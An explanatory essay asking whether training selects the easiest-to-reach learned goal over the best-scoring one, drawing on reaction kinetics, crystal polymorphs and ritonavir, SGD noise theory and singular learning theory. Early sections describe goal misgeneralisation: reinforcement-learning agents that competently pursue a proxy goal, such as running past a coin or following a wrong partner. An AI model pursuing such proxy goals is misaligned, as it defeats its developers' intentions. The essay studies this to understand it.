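# Does training select the most accessible solution rather than the best one? The case of learned goals

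## The chemistry behind the question, and what it means for a network to learn a goal

A neural network that learns by trial and error can learn to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. For example, an agent (a program that chooses actions) might steer a character through the obstacle-filled levels of a simple video game and earn a reward whenever the character reaches a coin. The coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. After enough practice, the character runs right, clears the obstacles and reliably collects the coin.

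Getting to the coin and getting to the right-hand end of the level fit that record equally well. On the training levels, both goals call for the same moves and earn the same reward, so the reward cannot have determined which one the agent learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, and their agent mostly ran past it to the end of the level. They suggest that running right is easier to learn. In general, they expect a stand-in goal, or proxy, to be easier to learn than the intended goal because it rests on simpler features of the scene or gives the agent more frequent feedback.

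The solution that training reaches most easily need not be the one that scores best. Chemists make a similar distinction between the product that forms fastest and the product that is most stable. The same ingredients can yield either, depending on temperature and time. The question is whether training selects goals by how easily it reaches them, as when a reaction yields the fastest-forming product, rather than by how well they score.

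### Kinetic and thermodynamic control

A chemical reaction can be drawn as a landscape seen from the side, with height representing energy (strictly, free energy, which also accounts for disorder). The reactant sits in a valley in the middle. A low pass on the left leads to a shallow valley, product A, and a higher pass on the right leads to a deeper valley, product B. Heat keeps the molecules jostling, and occasionally one gains enough energy to cross a pass. The height of the pass above the reactant's valley is the barrier, and the higher it is, the less often molecules cross. The depth of the valley on the far side represents the product's stability, and the lower pass does not have to lead to the deeper valley.

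Rates fall exponentially as barriers rise. Early on, before any molecules have come back over the passes, the products therefore stand in the ratio

A : B = exp[(barrier to B − barrier to A) / RT]

where R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. The formula assumes that the two reactions are alike in everything else that affects speed. If molecules can cross back and forth freely for long enough, the mixture reaches equilibrium and the ratio becomes

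B : A = exp[(energy of A − energy of B) / RT].

Stability does not appear in the early ratio, and barriers do not appear in the equilibrium ratio.

Suppose A's barrier is 5 kJ/mol lower than B's, while B is 5 kJ/mol more stable. At 298 K, about room temperature, RT is 2.48 kJ/mol, so a 5 kJ/mol difference gives a ratio of exp(5/2.48), or about 7.5. Early in the reaction, the mixture therefore holds about 7.5 parts of A to 1 of B, and at equilibrium the ratio is reversed.

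The gap between those times depends on how hard it is for A to turn back into the reactant. Suppose the barrier to A is 85 kJ/mol and A lies 20 kJ/mol below the reactant, which makes the return barrier 105 kJ/mol. The standard rate equation of chemistry then gives the reactant a half-life of a little over a minute at 298 K, while the drift from the early mixture to the equilibrium one has a half-life of about 25 days. At 348 K, with the same energies, the drift's half-life falls to under an hour. A chemist who checked the cold flask after an afternoon would find mostly A and see no sign that the mixture was still changing.

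In chemistry, a reaction is under kinetic control when its products are selected by how fast they form, and under thermodynamic control when they are selected by how stable they are. IUPAC's *kinetic control* (2025), an entry in the official chemistry glossary, applies the term to reaction conditions, including reaction times. So we can only say whether a reaction is under kinetic control if we specify its temperature and duration.

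The addition of hydrogen bromide (HBr) to butadiene, a chain of four carbon atoms, is the textbook case. The hydrogen attaches to a carbon at one end. The bromine attaches either to the carbon beside it, giving the 1,2 product, or to the carbon at the far end, giving the 1,4 product, which is more stable. OpenStax's *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control of Reactions* gives the measured proportions:

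| Conditions | 1,2 product (forms faster) | 1,4 product (more stable) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction at 0 °C | 71% | 29% |
| Reaction at 40 °C | 15% | 85% |
| Mixture made at 0 °C, then warmed to 40 °C with HBr present | moves slowly from 71% to 15% | moves slowly from 29% to 85% |

The warmed mixture is the strongest evidence of the three because its slow shift shows the existing products turning into each other. Heat changing which product forms faster could explain the two separate reactions on their own. By the formulas, these proportions correspond to a barrier difference of only about 2 kJ/mol and a stability difference of about 4.5 kJ/mol, so quite small differences are enough to reverse an outcome.

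Thermodynamic control needs reversible steps and enough time for them to reverse. Without both, the better product's stability has no influence on what forms. Kinetic and thermodynamic control can be told apart only when the fastest-forming product and the most stable product differ. If A had been both, it would have dominated from start to finish, and the chemist could not have determined why from the composition of the mixture.

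### Ostwald's rule and the case of ritonavir

Crystals show this conflict in a form closer to training, since crystallisation builds structure from disorder. Many substances can pack into several crystal structures, called polymorphs, and under given conditions normally only one of them is the most stable. In 1897 the German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed that a substance leaving an unstable state usually passes first to the "nearest" state instead of the most stable one. Frenkel (2008) gives Ostwald's own example of mercury iodide, which first crystallises in a yellow form and later turns into the stable red one. The yellow form is metastable, meaning that it survives small disturbances although a more stable state exists. Metastable states can last a very long time, as with diamond, which is metastable with respect to graphite.

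The usual explanation lies in how crystals start. A crystal begins as a tiny cluster. Forming its surface takes energy, while forming its interior releases it. Surface grows with the square of the radius and volume with the cube, so the surface term outweighs the interior term in a small cluster, which tends to dissolve. Only a cluster that grows past a critical size by chance keeps growing. For a round cluster, the energy barrier to reaching that size is 16πγ³/3g², where γ is the energy needed per unit of surface and g is the energy released per unit of volume. If a less stable form has both a γ and a g 20% lower than the stable form's, its barrier is 0.8³/0.8², or 0.8 times as high. If the stable form's barrier were thirty times the thermal energy, the less stable form would start about 400 times as often.

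This explains the rule only if less stable forms tend to have lower surface energies, and Frenkel objects that this tendency would itself need explaining. Meister (2025), in *Ostwald's step rule*, raises another difficulty. On the nucleation account, a strong enough driving force should make the stable form appear directly, yet dolomite and quartz, two of the most common minerals in sedimentary rock, do not precipitate directly from water while the solution can still form one of their less stable relatives. In earlier slides, Meister cites a general relation in which more soluble, and so less stable, forms have lower surface energies, but notes that it has exceptions. For complicated materials, Frenkel suggests that when a substance has a great many possible crystal forms, the first to appear is unlikely to happen to be the most stable.

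Meister would read "nearest" as "having the lowest barrier", which would turn the rule of thumb into a physical law. But the law would then mean little more than that the easiest form to make is the one that gets made. Ostwald's observation was informative because the easiest form to make is so often the less stable one. Similarly, the claim that training a neural network finds the accessible solution is true by definition unless someone measures accessibility separately from the outcome.

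Ostwald came close to making his rule untestable. When the stable form seemed to crystallise directly, he replied that a metastable form had probably appeared and vanished too quickly to see, and he admitted that nobody could check this at the time. In a 2008 experiment discussed in Frenkel's commentary, Sung-Yoon Chung and colleagues checked it in one material, lithium iron phosphate. They watched it crystallise under an electron microscope and saw several short-lived forms appear before the stable one.

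Other materials follow Ostwald's rule less closely, and a recent experiment shows that which form appears first can depend on both how quickly crystals start and how quickly they then grow. Cardew, Cruz-Cabeza and colleagues (2026), in *Nucleation and Growth Kinetics in a Polymorphic System*, recorded 3,434 crystallisations of tolfenamic acid, an anti-inflammatory drug whose stable form is white and whose metastable form is yellow. Under most conditions the stable form started more often, contrary to the usual explanation of Ostwald's rule. But once started, the metastable form took only about a third as long to become detectable. In nearly every batch the first vial to crystallise was yellow, although most vials overall were white. Ostwald's rule is therefore a tendency, and even where it seems to hold, the reason may not be that the stable form is slow to start.

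The most costly known example of a late-arriving stable form is the HIV drug ritonavir. Abbott Laboratories began selling it in 1996, in semisolid capsules based on the only crystal form anyone had seen, Form I. In 1998 a second form, Form II, precipitated inside the capsules. It was more stable and much less soluble, so the capsules failed their dissolution tests and Abbott had to withdraw the drug temporarily (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015, *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*). One part per million of Form II was enough to seed a solution, and laboratories exposed to it could no longer make Form I, though chemists later recovered Form I under controlled conditions. By the time a reformulated drug returned to the market, after its approval in 1999, Abbott had lost an estimated $250 million or more in revenue.

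Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, put the measured energy difference between the two crystal forms at only 2–3 kJ/mol. Form II is more stable because it has a fuller set of hydrogen bonds, but the molecule must adopt a rare and unfavourable shape to form them, which probably delayed the form's appearance. The 2025 calculations show that present-day methods would have revealed Form II in advance. These methods still model the speed of nucleation and growth poorly, so Abbott could have learned that a more stable crystal existed, but not when it would appear. Which form is more stable also depends on conditions. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, reversed the order of the two forms by grinding them in a ball mill.

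Several writers have applied this chemistry to neural networks, mostly to describe their internal machinery. *Deep learning and precipitation reactions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, likens the formation of circuits (the sub-computations inside a network) to the nucleation, growth and rearrangement of a precipitate. *The Kinetics of Training* (2026) uses a rate equation modelled on nucleation to describe when capabilities appear in language models. Another essay, *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, extends the analogy to how goal-directed behaviour emerges. These analogies suggest hypotheses, but whether goals in particular follow them has to be checked in training runs.

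### How a network is trained

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In the coin game, its input is the picture on the screen and its output is a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, a number that is small when the outputs are good by the developers' measure.

The usual method is gradient descent. It starts from random parameters. At each step the computer works out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

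new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

The gradient is the slope at the current point, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. In practice, the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples, so the path downhill is noisy. The rule uses only local information, so a much better solution on the far side of a ridge has no effect on the next step. This is why the comparison with chemistry is appealing.

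Developers often add weight decay, which pushes parameters towards smaller values. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters, so training lowers the loss on the examples plus this penalty. Two solutions that fit the examples equally well can therefore have different totals. From here on, "the lowest-loss solution" means the one with the lowest total, including any penalties. An accessible solution is one that training reaches quickly, or with high probability, from its starting point, whatever its total.

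In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and during training the algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters so that moves followed by more reward than expected become more probable. Nobody supplies the correct move for each picture. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A policy can earn the maximum reward without containing anything that refers to the reward or to the object that produced it, so an agent rewarded for coins may have learned nothing about them.

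The training distribution is the set of situations that the network encounters in training. Out-of-distribution behaviour is what the network does in situations of a different kind, such as a level with the coin in the middle. The network still produces moves there, but no training step scored them.

### What counts as a learned goal

A learned goal here means a pattern of behaviour in new situations that is well described as pursuing something, whatever goes on inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses the idea in this way. It counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if the behaviour can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well, and it doesn't require the network to represent the goal internally or desire to pursue it.

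One of their examples shows what the definition includes and excludes. They studied an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside a partner that already knew the order. When they replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it, steering skilfully around obstacles while its reward became increasingly negative. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. Only following the partner counts as pursuing a goal, because that behaviour is competent and directed at something. This kind of error is called goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

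Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal test, which compares two probabilities for the path a policy takes through a new environment. The first is the probability that an agent maximising some reward would take that path, averaged over many possible rewards. The second is the probability that an arbitrary fixed policy with no aim would take it. If the first is higher on average, and the agent still earns little of the intended reward, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities explicitly only in a small grid world. In richer environments, researchers look at what the agent does and propose a goal that fits.

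That leaves room for error, since several goals may fit the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a level may have learned to move right or to reach the tall wall there, and only a further test can distinguish the two. Any statement about a learned goal is therefore relative to the situations in which researchers have tested the agent.

### Ties and traps

The question of whether training selects the most accessible goal rather than the best one takes two forms that differ in how much the objective could have influenced which goal the network learned.

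In a tie, such as the coin game, two solutions score equally in training and differ only on new inputs. Shah and colleagues describe this as two parameter settings that both perform well on the training data but diverge on the test data. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting point. Mirror-image molecules are a close equivalent in chemistry. They have the same energy, so equilibrium yields equal amounts, and a surplus of either must come from a difference in rates. However, two policies that earn equal reward may still differ on the full training objective. Under weight decay, a policy that works with smaller parameters has the better total score, so training that seems to select the easier solution may simply be selecting the one that does better on the objective.

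Training is in a trap when it stays at one solution even though another scores strictly better. The drug ritonavir was in a similar trap before 1998. Its crystal Form II had lower free energy than Form I, but the drug stayed in Form I because nothing had yet started the change.

Evidence of a tie does not show that there is a trap, though it is often used that way. The agent that runs past the coin lost no reward in training by learning to run right. Its behaviour shows that training favoured one of several equally rewarded goals, but not that training would still favour that goal if it earned less reward. Similarly, a surplus of one mirror image does not show that a reaction would form a less stable product instead of a more stable one. With more training on the same levels, tied goals would still earn equal reward, but an agent might escape a trap if the barrier is low enough for the noise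 in training to carry it across.

New data can turn a tie into a possible trap. Once some training levels have the coin in the middle, going for the coin earns more reward than running right. If the agent still runs right, it is losing reward by keeping the more accessible policy. Langosco and colleagues report partial evidence of this in a maze game. They placed the target at random within a region near the upper right corner, so heading for the corner no longer worked perfectly, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A tie can't explain that result, but to call it a trap, we would also need to know that the network could implement the better policy and that training had stopped moving towards it.

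Both forms of the question compare solutions by their score, but developers may be rewarding the wrong thing. In that case, the lowest-loss solution is not the intended goal, and an agent that stopped at an easier solution could behave better than one that reached the optimum.

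## Stating what is compared: stability, barriers and temperature in training

In chemistry, the most stable product is the one with the lowest free energy. It need not have the lowest energy, because free energy also depends on the number of ways its molecules can arrange themselves. Similarly, a neural network's most stable solution need not be the one with the lowest loss. Even if training could move freely between solutions indefinitely, it might most often end up at one with a higher loss.

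Training may therefore favour the solution that is easiest to reach, the one with the lowest loss, or the one with the lowest free energy. To tell these apart, we need to identify what each chemical term corresponds to in training.

| In a reaction | In training | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Loss, including penalties such as weight decay | Compute it on the training data |
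| Entropy | Logarithm of the volume of parameter settings that give the same solution | Sample parameters at random or around a trained network |
| Barrier | Rise in loss along the easiest route out of a solution | Search for paths between trained networks |
| Temperature | Strength of the noise in the training steps | Estimate it from the learning rate and batch size, or from fluctuations |
| Reversibility | Whether training can leave a solution and come back | Start training at the solution and watch |

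### Solutions and how easily training reaches them

Chemists count molecules of a product without tracking the exact position of every atom. A solution in training likewise has to be the class of all parameter settings that produce the same outputs or, for a learned goal, the same behaviour in the situations of interest. Such classes are large. For example, swapping two neurons in the same layer together with all their connections changes the parameters but not the outputs.

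If training wandered freely among parameter settings with equal loss, it would spend time in each solution in proportion to that solution's volume. A solution with a thousand times the volume of another would turn up a thousand times as often.

A solution with a large volume may still be hard to reach. Networks start from random parameters in one part of the space, and their path depends on the slopes they meet. *Power-law escape rate of SGD* (Mori, Ziyin and colleagues, 2021) defines the basin of attraction of a minimum (the bottom of a valley in the loss) as the set of starting points from which descent without noise ends there. The share of likely starting points that lead to a solution can differ greatly from that solution's share of the volume.

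Researchers also need to measure accessibility separately from which solution training selects. They could train separate networks on tasks where only one of the two solutions works and compare how many steps each network takes to learn. In the coin game, one set of levels would contain no coin and reward the agent for reaching the end, while another would place the coin at random. The comparison is imperfect because changing the levels also changes the loss landscape, but it estimates how quickly a network learns each solution when the other doesn't work.

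### Gradient noise as heat

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the noisy kind that works from small random batches, resembles a particle that rolls downhill while molecules knock it about. Physicists describe such a particle with the Langevin equation. For a network with parameters θ, it becomes

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

In each short interval dt, the parameters move down the slope of the loss L and receive a random kick, dW, whose strength depends on the temperature T. Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

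If the kicks are equally strong everywhere and in every direction, the probability of finding the network at θ eventually becomes proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), wherever it started. The total probability of all the settings that belong to one solution is then proportional to exp(−F/T), where F is the solution's free energy, its average loss minus T times its entropy. In this long-run state, the counterpart of thermodynamic control, a solution is more probable if it has a lower loss or a larger volume, and volume matters more at higher temperatures.

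How long the network takes to reach that balance is a separate matter. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers worked out how long a particle takes, on average, to escape from a valley. With only one direction of movement, the time is

τ = 2π / √(h_a h_b) × exp(ΔL / T)

where ΔL is the height of the pass above the valley floor, and h_a and h_b are the sizes of the curvature at the floor and at the pass. A barrier of 10 times the temperature multiplies the escape time by about 22,000, and a barrier of 20 times the temperature multiplies it by about 490 million. The loss on the far side of the pass does not appear in the formula. If a run is short compared with τ, its outcome depends on which valley it entered first, which is the counterpart of kinetic control.

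The usual estimate of T is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, since longer steps amplify the noise and larger batches average it out. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, measured a temperature instead. They trained image classifiers for 1.6 million steps at fixed learning rates, and recorded the loss and the spread of the parameters once both had settled. They defined temperature as the change in loss per unit change in entropy as the learning rate varied. SGD minimises free energy by construction under this definition, so the experiments tested whether such a temperature existed over a wide range of learning rates and rose with the learning rate.

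It did in a network too small to memorise its training images. But in a larger network that could fit every image, loss and entropy kept falling at low learning rates, and the temperature decayed towards zero. When a network can fit every example perfectly, each example's gradient vanishes at the optimum, so the noise vanishes too. Little noise is then left to move the network between two solutions that both fit every example, so it will tend to stay at whichever it reached first.

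Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that many large models cannot memorise their training sets, but that developers often train these models further on small datasets that the models can fit completely. The freezing is therefore more likely in this later training. It may not occur in reinforcement learning, where the agent's random choices add noise.

A network may not have a single temperature. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025) describes a way to estimate temperature from how fast individual parameters move. This method gives each layer its own temperature, which depends on the training settings in a more complicated way than the usual estimate does.

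### Where the comparison with heat fails

Heat acts on a molecule with the same strength in every direction. Gradient noise does not. Near a minimum, it is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, as Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) found in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*. Their escape time for SGD is

τ = (2π / h_b) × exp[(2BΔL / η) × (s/h_a + (1 − s)/h_b)]

where B is the batch size, η is the learning rate and s is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the path. The sharper the valley, the larger h_a and the smaller the exponent, so SGD leaves sharp valleys exponentially faster than flat ones behind equally high passes.

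With a batch of 128, a learning rate of 0.1, a barrier of 0.01 and a curvature of 5 at both points, the formula gives an average escape time of about 2,100 steps. Doubling the batch raises it to about 350,000. Training could therefore soon leave a solution with the smaller batch but end there with the larger one.

Gradient noise also varies from place to place. Mori and colleagues found that, for squared-error loss, it shrinks in proportion to the loss. The escape rate then depends on the ratio between the loss at the pass and the loss at the valley floor, raised to a power, rather than on the difference between them. If the power is 20, a climb from 0.10 to 0.11 slows escape by a factor of about 7, while a climb from 0.01 to 0.02 slows it by a factor of about a million, although both barriers are 0.01 high. On this account, training escapes poor solutions fairly easily, and the solutions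 where it stays stuck already have low loss.

Both escape formulas treat training as continuous motion with weak noise. Real steps have a finite size, and *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that the continuous theory underestimates how often SGD escapes. *On Large Batch Training and Sharp Minima* (2021) adds that Kramers's formula describes trapping over finite times but fails in the limit of infinite time. The formulas are therefore better for identifying what slows escape than for predicting how many steps it will take in a given run.

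The end state of training also differs from thermal equilibrium. At equilibrium, every change happens as often as its reverse, a condition called detailed balance. SGD generally violates this condition because its noise depends on position and direction. Training can settle into a steady state in which the parameters keep circulating and their distribution does not follow exp(−L/T).

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, found that a small network that recognises handwritten digits departed clearly from equilibrium. At equilibrium, the parameters should fluctuate most in the flattest directions, but in this network they fluctuated least there. Their variance was roughly inversely proportional to the fourth power of flatness.

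Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, attribute part of the irreversibility to the finite size of the steps, which acts like an extra penalty on large gradients. When they cut an image classifier's learning rate partway through training, its gradients grew, as expected if the cut weakened this penalty. Even a long run at a steady learning rate may therefore favour a solution other than the one with the lowest F.

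Developers rarely hold the learning rate constant. For example, in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) trained image classifiers for 200 passes through the data and divided the learning rate by five on four occasions. If the temperature is proportional to the learning rate, it ends 625 times lower than it began, and the exponent in Kramers's formula grows by the same factor. As in a chemist's flask plunged into ice, the final mixture keeps roughly the proportions it had when the network became too cold to cross its barriers.

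Paths of low loss connect many of the minima that independent runs find. There may therefore be no loss barrier between these minima, which makes the picture of separate valleys with passes between them doubtful too. Yet SGD rarely travels along these paths. Di Carlo and colleagues found that the curvature rises away from the ends, which makes the paths narrower in the middle. When they placed networks partway along a path and kept them on it during further training, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where the loss rose slightly on the way. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made the drift faster, as expected if noise causes it.

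A narrow stretch of a low-loss path acts as a barrier because few parameter settings there have a low loss. If the noise were uniform and the curvature in 100 independent directions were twice as high in the middle of the path as at the end, the network would visit the middle about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) times less often than a stretch of equal length at the end. Raising the temperature would not help the network cross, because this kind of barrier grows in proportion to the temperature. Finding a low-loss path between two solutions therefore does not show that training can move between them.

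### Why a worse-scoring solution can win at equilibrium

Bayesian learning can be used to calculate what equilibrium would favour. It starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over all parameter settings, and each example shifts probability towards the settings that predicted it well. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nL), where L is its average loss per example. Apart from the prior, this is the equilibrium of the Langevin equation at a temperature of 1/n, so adding data works like lowering the temperature.

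Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes where this probability concentrates when many settings fit the data equally well, as they do in neural networks. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the LLC using the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's own loss. This volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller.

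Suppose a network has two parameters, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is x², y has no effect and the settings form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is x⁴, the strip's width is proportional to ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. A solution with a lower LLC constrains the parameters less tightly, and is simpler in this sense.

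The free energy follows from this volume. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL) leaves little probability for settings whose loss is more than about 1/n above the solution's. The settings that remain have a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The solution's total probability is therefore roughly exp(−nL) × n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of this is

F = nL + λ log n

where smaller terms, including the prior's contribution, are left out and the logarithm is natural. (This F is the earlier free energy divided by the temperature.) The solution with the lowest F holds the most probability.

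Now compare a simple solution with a more complex one that has a lower loss. The complex solution saves n × (difference in loss) but costs an extra (difference in LLC) × log n. The saving grows faster than the cost, so the complex solution takes over at a critical sample size n*, given by

n* / log n* = (difference in LLC) / (difference in loss)

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for reinforcement learning, with regret in place of loss. Regret is the shortfall from the highest achievable reward. The paper also reports that an agent in a small gridworld developed in the predicted direction.

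For example, if the LLCs differ by 20 and the losses by 0.01, the ratio is 2,000 and n* is about 19,800. At 5,000 examples, the better solution's lower loss reduces its free energy by 50 units relative to the simpler one, but its greater complexity adds 170, so the simpler and worse solution is favored by a factor of e¹²⁰. The preference reverses abruptly near n*. The simpler solution is favored by about 1,100 to 1 at 19,000 examples, and the better one by about 57,000 to 1 at 21,000. The prior can move the crossing point, but a difference of 10 units would shift it by only about 1,100 examples.

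Below n*, the higher-loss solution is favored even though the learner can freely reach the better one. A training run that ends at a simple solution with a higher loss is therefore not, by itself, evidence of kinetic control. The run could be trapped, or it could be at equilibrium with too little data or too much noise for the better solution's lower loss to outweigh its greater complexity.

When solutions have equal loss, only the complexity term separates them. *Patterning (2026)* describes the LLC as determining which of several equal-loss solutions Bayesian learning favours. If the LLCs differ by just 1, the simpler solution is favoured by about n to 1, and this advantage grows with more data. So on both accounts, we would expect an agent to learn the simpler of two equally rewarded goals, as it does in the coin game.

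The order in which solutions appear is just as ambiguous. Elliott and colleagues apply their formula to training by setting n to the number of episodes the agent has experienced so far. Simple policies with high regret should then appear before complex policies with low regret. Ostwald's rule describes the same order in crystals, where the usual explanation is a difference in barriers.

### Whether Bayesian theory describes gradient descent

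*Math for AI safety (2026)* points out that singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not directly cover SGD. A Bayesian learner can move its probability to any part of the parameter space, however high the loss barriers in between, but SGD has to cross or go around them. Using the Bayesian result to predict what SGD selects therefore assumes that barriers do not matter, which is the point in dispute.

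One argument for using it is that SGD resembles a Bayesian sampler. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) shows that SGD formally samples from a Bayesian distribution at some temperature if, among other conditions, the batches are much smaller than the dataset and the gradient noise changes slowly with the parameters. Mori and colleagues found that the noise changes with the loss, so the second condition is unlikely to hold all the way from one solution to another.

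There is also some direct evidence. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found that the probability of SGD arriving at a particular function correlates with the function's Bayesian probability, although the match was weaker with 20% of the training labels randomised.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) analyses a learner that has already reached zero loss and keeps moving under uniform noise. The results suggest that it drifts towards regions of lower LLC and ends in the simplest region it can reach without leaving zero loss. Free energy would then determine the direction of drift, but only among the regions reachable from the starting point. Larsson does not prove that the process converges to this limit, and the analysis does not cover networks with non-smooth components, such as the widely used ReLU units, or noise that depends on curvature.

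In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) found that late in training, parameters spread more slowly than they would under ordinary random motion, as if they were moving through porous rock. In their model, SGD settles into a Bayesian distribution adjusted for accessibility, meaning how easily SGD can reach each region.

They tested this on small networks that learned to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points. SGD landed in one cluster of solutions more often than the Bayesian calculation implied, and the correction removed nearly all of the difference. But they chose the scale of the correction to fit the observed results, so this is weaker support than a prediction made in advance. They also assume that training approaches a steady state, though they acknowledge that it may not.

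*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, which does not require equilibrium across the whole parameter space. But a model of one neighbourhood cannot explain why training arrived there rather than somewhere else.

A separate objection is that the formula may fail even for Bayesian learning. The LessWrong post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning, but not the thermodynamic theory* accepts that the theory is correct given enough data, but argues that networks have so many parameters that the amount required may be unattainable. It also argues that the formula depends on exact flatness in the loss, which small imperfections destroy.

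One of the post's examples is a network that learns addition on a clock face. Another theory, which experiments support, attributes that network's free energy to each neuron drawing its weights independently from a fixed distribution, not to the volume around any one solution. The post's other example is factoring a large matrix into two smaller ones. If the large matrix resembles those in real networks, its components fade gradually instead of dropping to exactly zero, and the formula is wrong even about how fast free energy grows.

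If the objection is right, the figure of 19,800 illustrates a mechanism, but such a figure should not be calculated for a real network. The mechanism does not depend on free energy taking the form nL + λ log n. Free energy is always the negative logarithm of a solution's total probability, so a solution with enough extra volume can still beat one with a lower loss. The post also supports measuring free energy and related quantities in networks, and disputes only the claim that singular learning theory explains the results.

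### Tests that separate speed from stability

Researchers can look for cases where networks learn the smaller-volume solution faster than the larger-volume one, and see which one training produces. They can estimate volume by drawing parameters at random, or estimate the LLC of a trained solution. Hoogland and colleagues estimate the LLC by adding noise to a trained network while a spring-like penalty keeps it near its starting point. The less the loss rises on average, the lower the LLC. Researchers have to estimate learning speed from separate training runs.

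Training the network for longer tests whether its early solution lasts. If the network reached that solution first because it formed fastest, a better one may replace it once the network has had time to cross the barrier. The amount of data and the learning rate need to stay fixed, because changing either also changes which solution is favoured at equilibrium. If the network switches after seeing many new examples, the cause could simply be that the amount of data has passed n*.

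If the mixture of solutions doesn't change, it may be at equilibrium, or the barrier between the solutions may be too high to cross. Researchers can tell which by starting some networks at each solution and training them all in the same way. At equilibrium, both groups end up with the same proportions of each solution, while if the barrier is too high, each group stays where it began.

Repeating the run with different random starting points, or with the same examples in a different order, tests whether the outcome depends on the path. Once a system has reached equilibrium, its state no longer depends on how it got there. Runs can still disagree at equilibrium, because two solutions with similar free energies would both appear. A lasting link between the early part of a run and its result would be stronger evidence against equilibrium. For example, networks that see one kind of example first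 might still favour the matching solution long after all the networks have seen the same data.

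## Comparing how common a solution is with how fast it is learned: the simplicity-bias evidence

Trained networks tend to compute simpler functions than their data require, and to learn simple functions before complicated ones. Both tendencies are called simplicity bias, which has two rival explanations. One is that simple functions occupy more of the parameter space, so almost any method that fits the data will probably end at one of them. This resembles selection by stability, since a larger volume lowers a solution's free energy. The other is that gradient descent learns simple functions sooner and stops when one of them fits the data, which is selection by speed.

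Much of the evidence suits both explanations, because the commonest function that fits the data is often also the quickest to learn.

### How much room simple functions take up

The volume of a function is the probability that a network with randomly drawn parameters computes it. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis studied the map from parameters to functions in untrained networks. They found that volumes varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially as functions became more complex, according to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026).

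Redundancy explains much of this. Suppose each weight in a network can take eight values. If one function requires specific values for 20 weights and another requires them for 30, with the remaining weights free, the first has 8¹⁰, or about a billion, times as many parameter settings as the second.

Gon Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) used this kind of counting to prove that randomly chosen networks can generalise, meaning that they perform well on new inputs. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, extended the proof to weights that vary continuously. They consider a network with W neurons in each of D layers, drawn uniformly at random from all those that fit n training examples. If a smaller network with w neurons in each of d layers could also explain the data, the random network errs on a share of new inputs no greater than about

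wdWD / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network can contain the small one as long as the weights feeding the small network's own neurons stay near particular values. There are about wWD of these, out of roughly W²D. With w = 5, W = 100 and D = 10, that is 5,000 weights out of 100,000, so the other 95,000 can vary freely and the simple function has an enormous volume.

Good generalisation therefore does not require gradient descent to prefer simple functions. But if a share ε of the training labels is wrong, the theorem's bound on the error becomes about Wε, which is uninformative for a network 100 neurons wide once 1% of the labels are wrong. The theorem also concerns random choice, so trained networks may generalise for a different reason.

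### Whether training finds the commonest functions

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* directly compares training with random choice. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits using 10,000 images. The researchers trained it a million times from different random starting points and stopped each run once it classified every training image correctly. They identified each function by the labels it gave 100 test images, which allows about 10³⁰ functions. To estimate how often random choice would produce each function, they used an approximation that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

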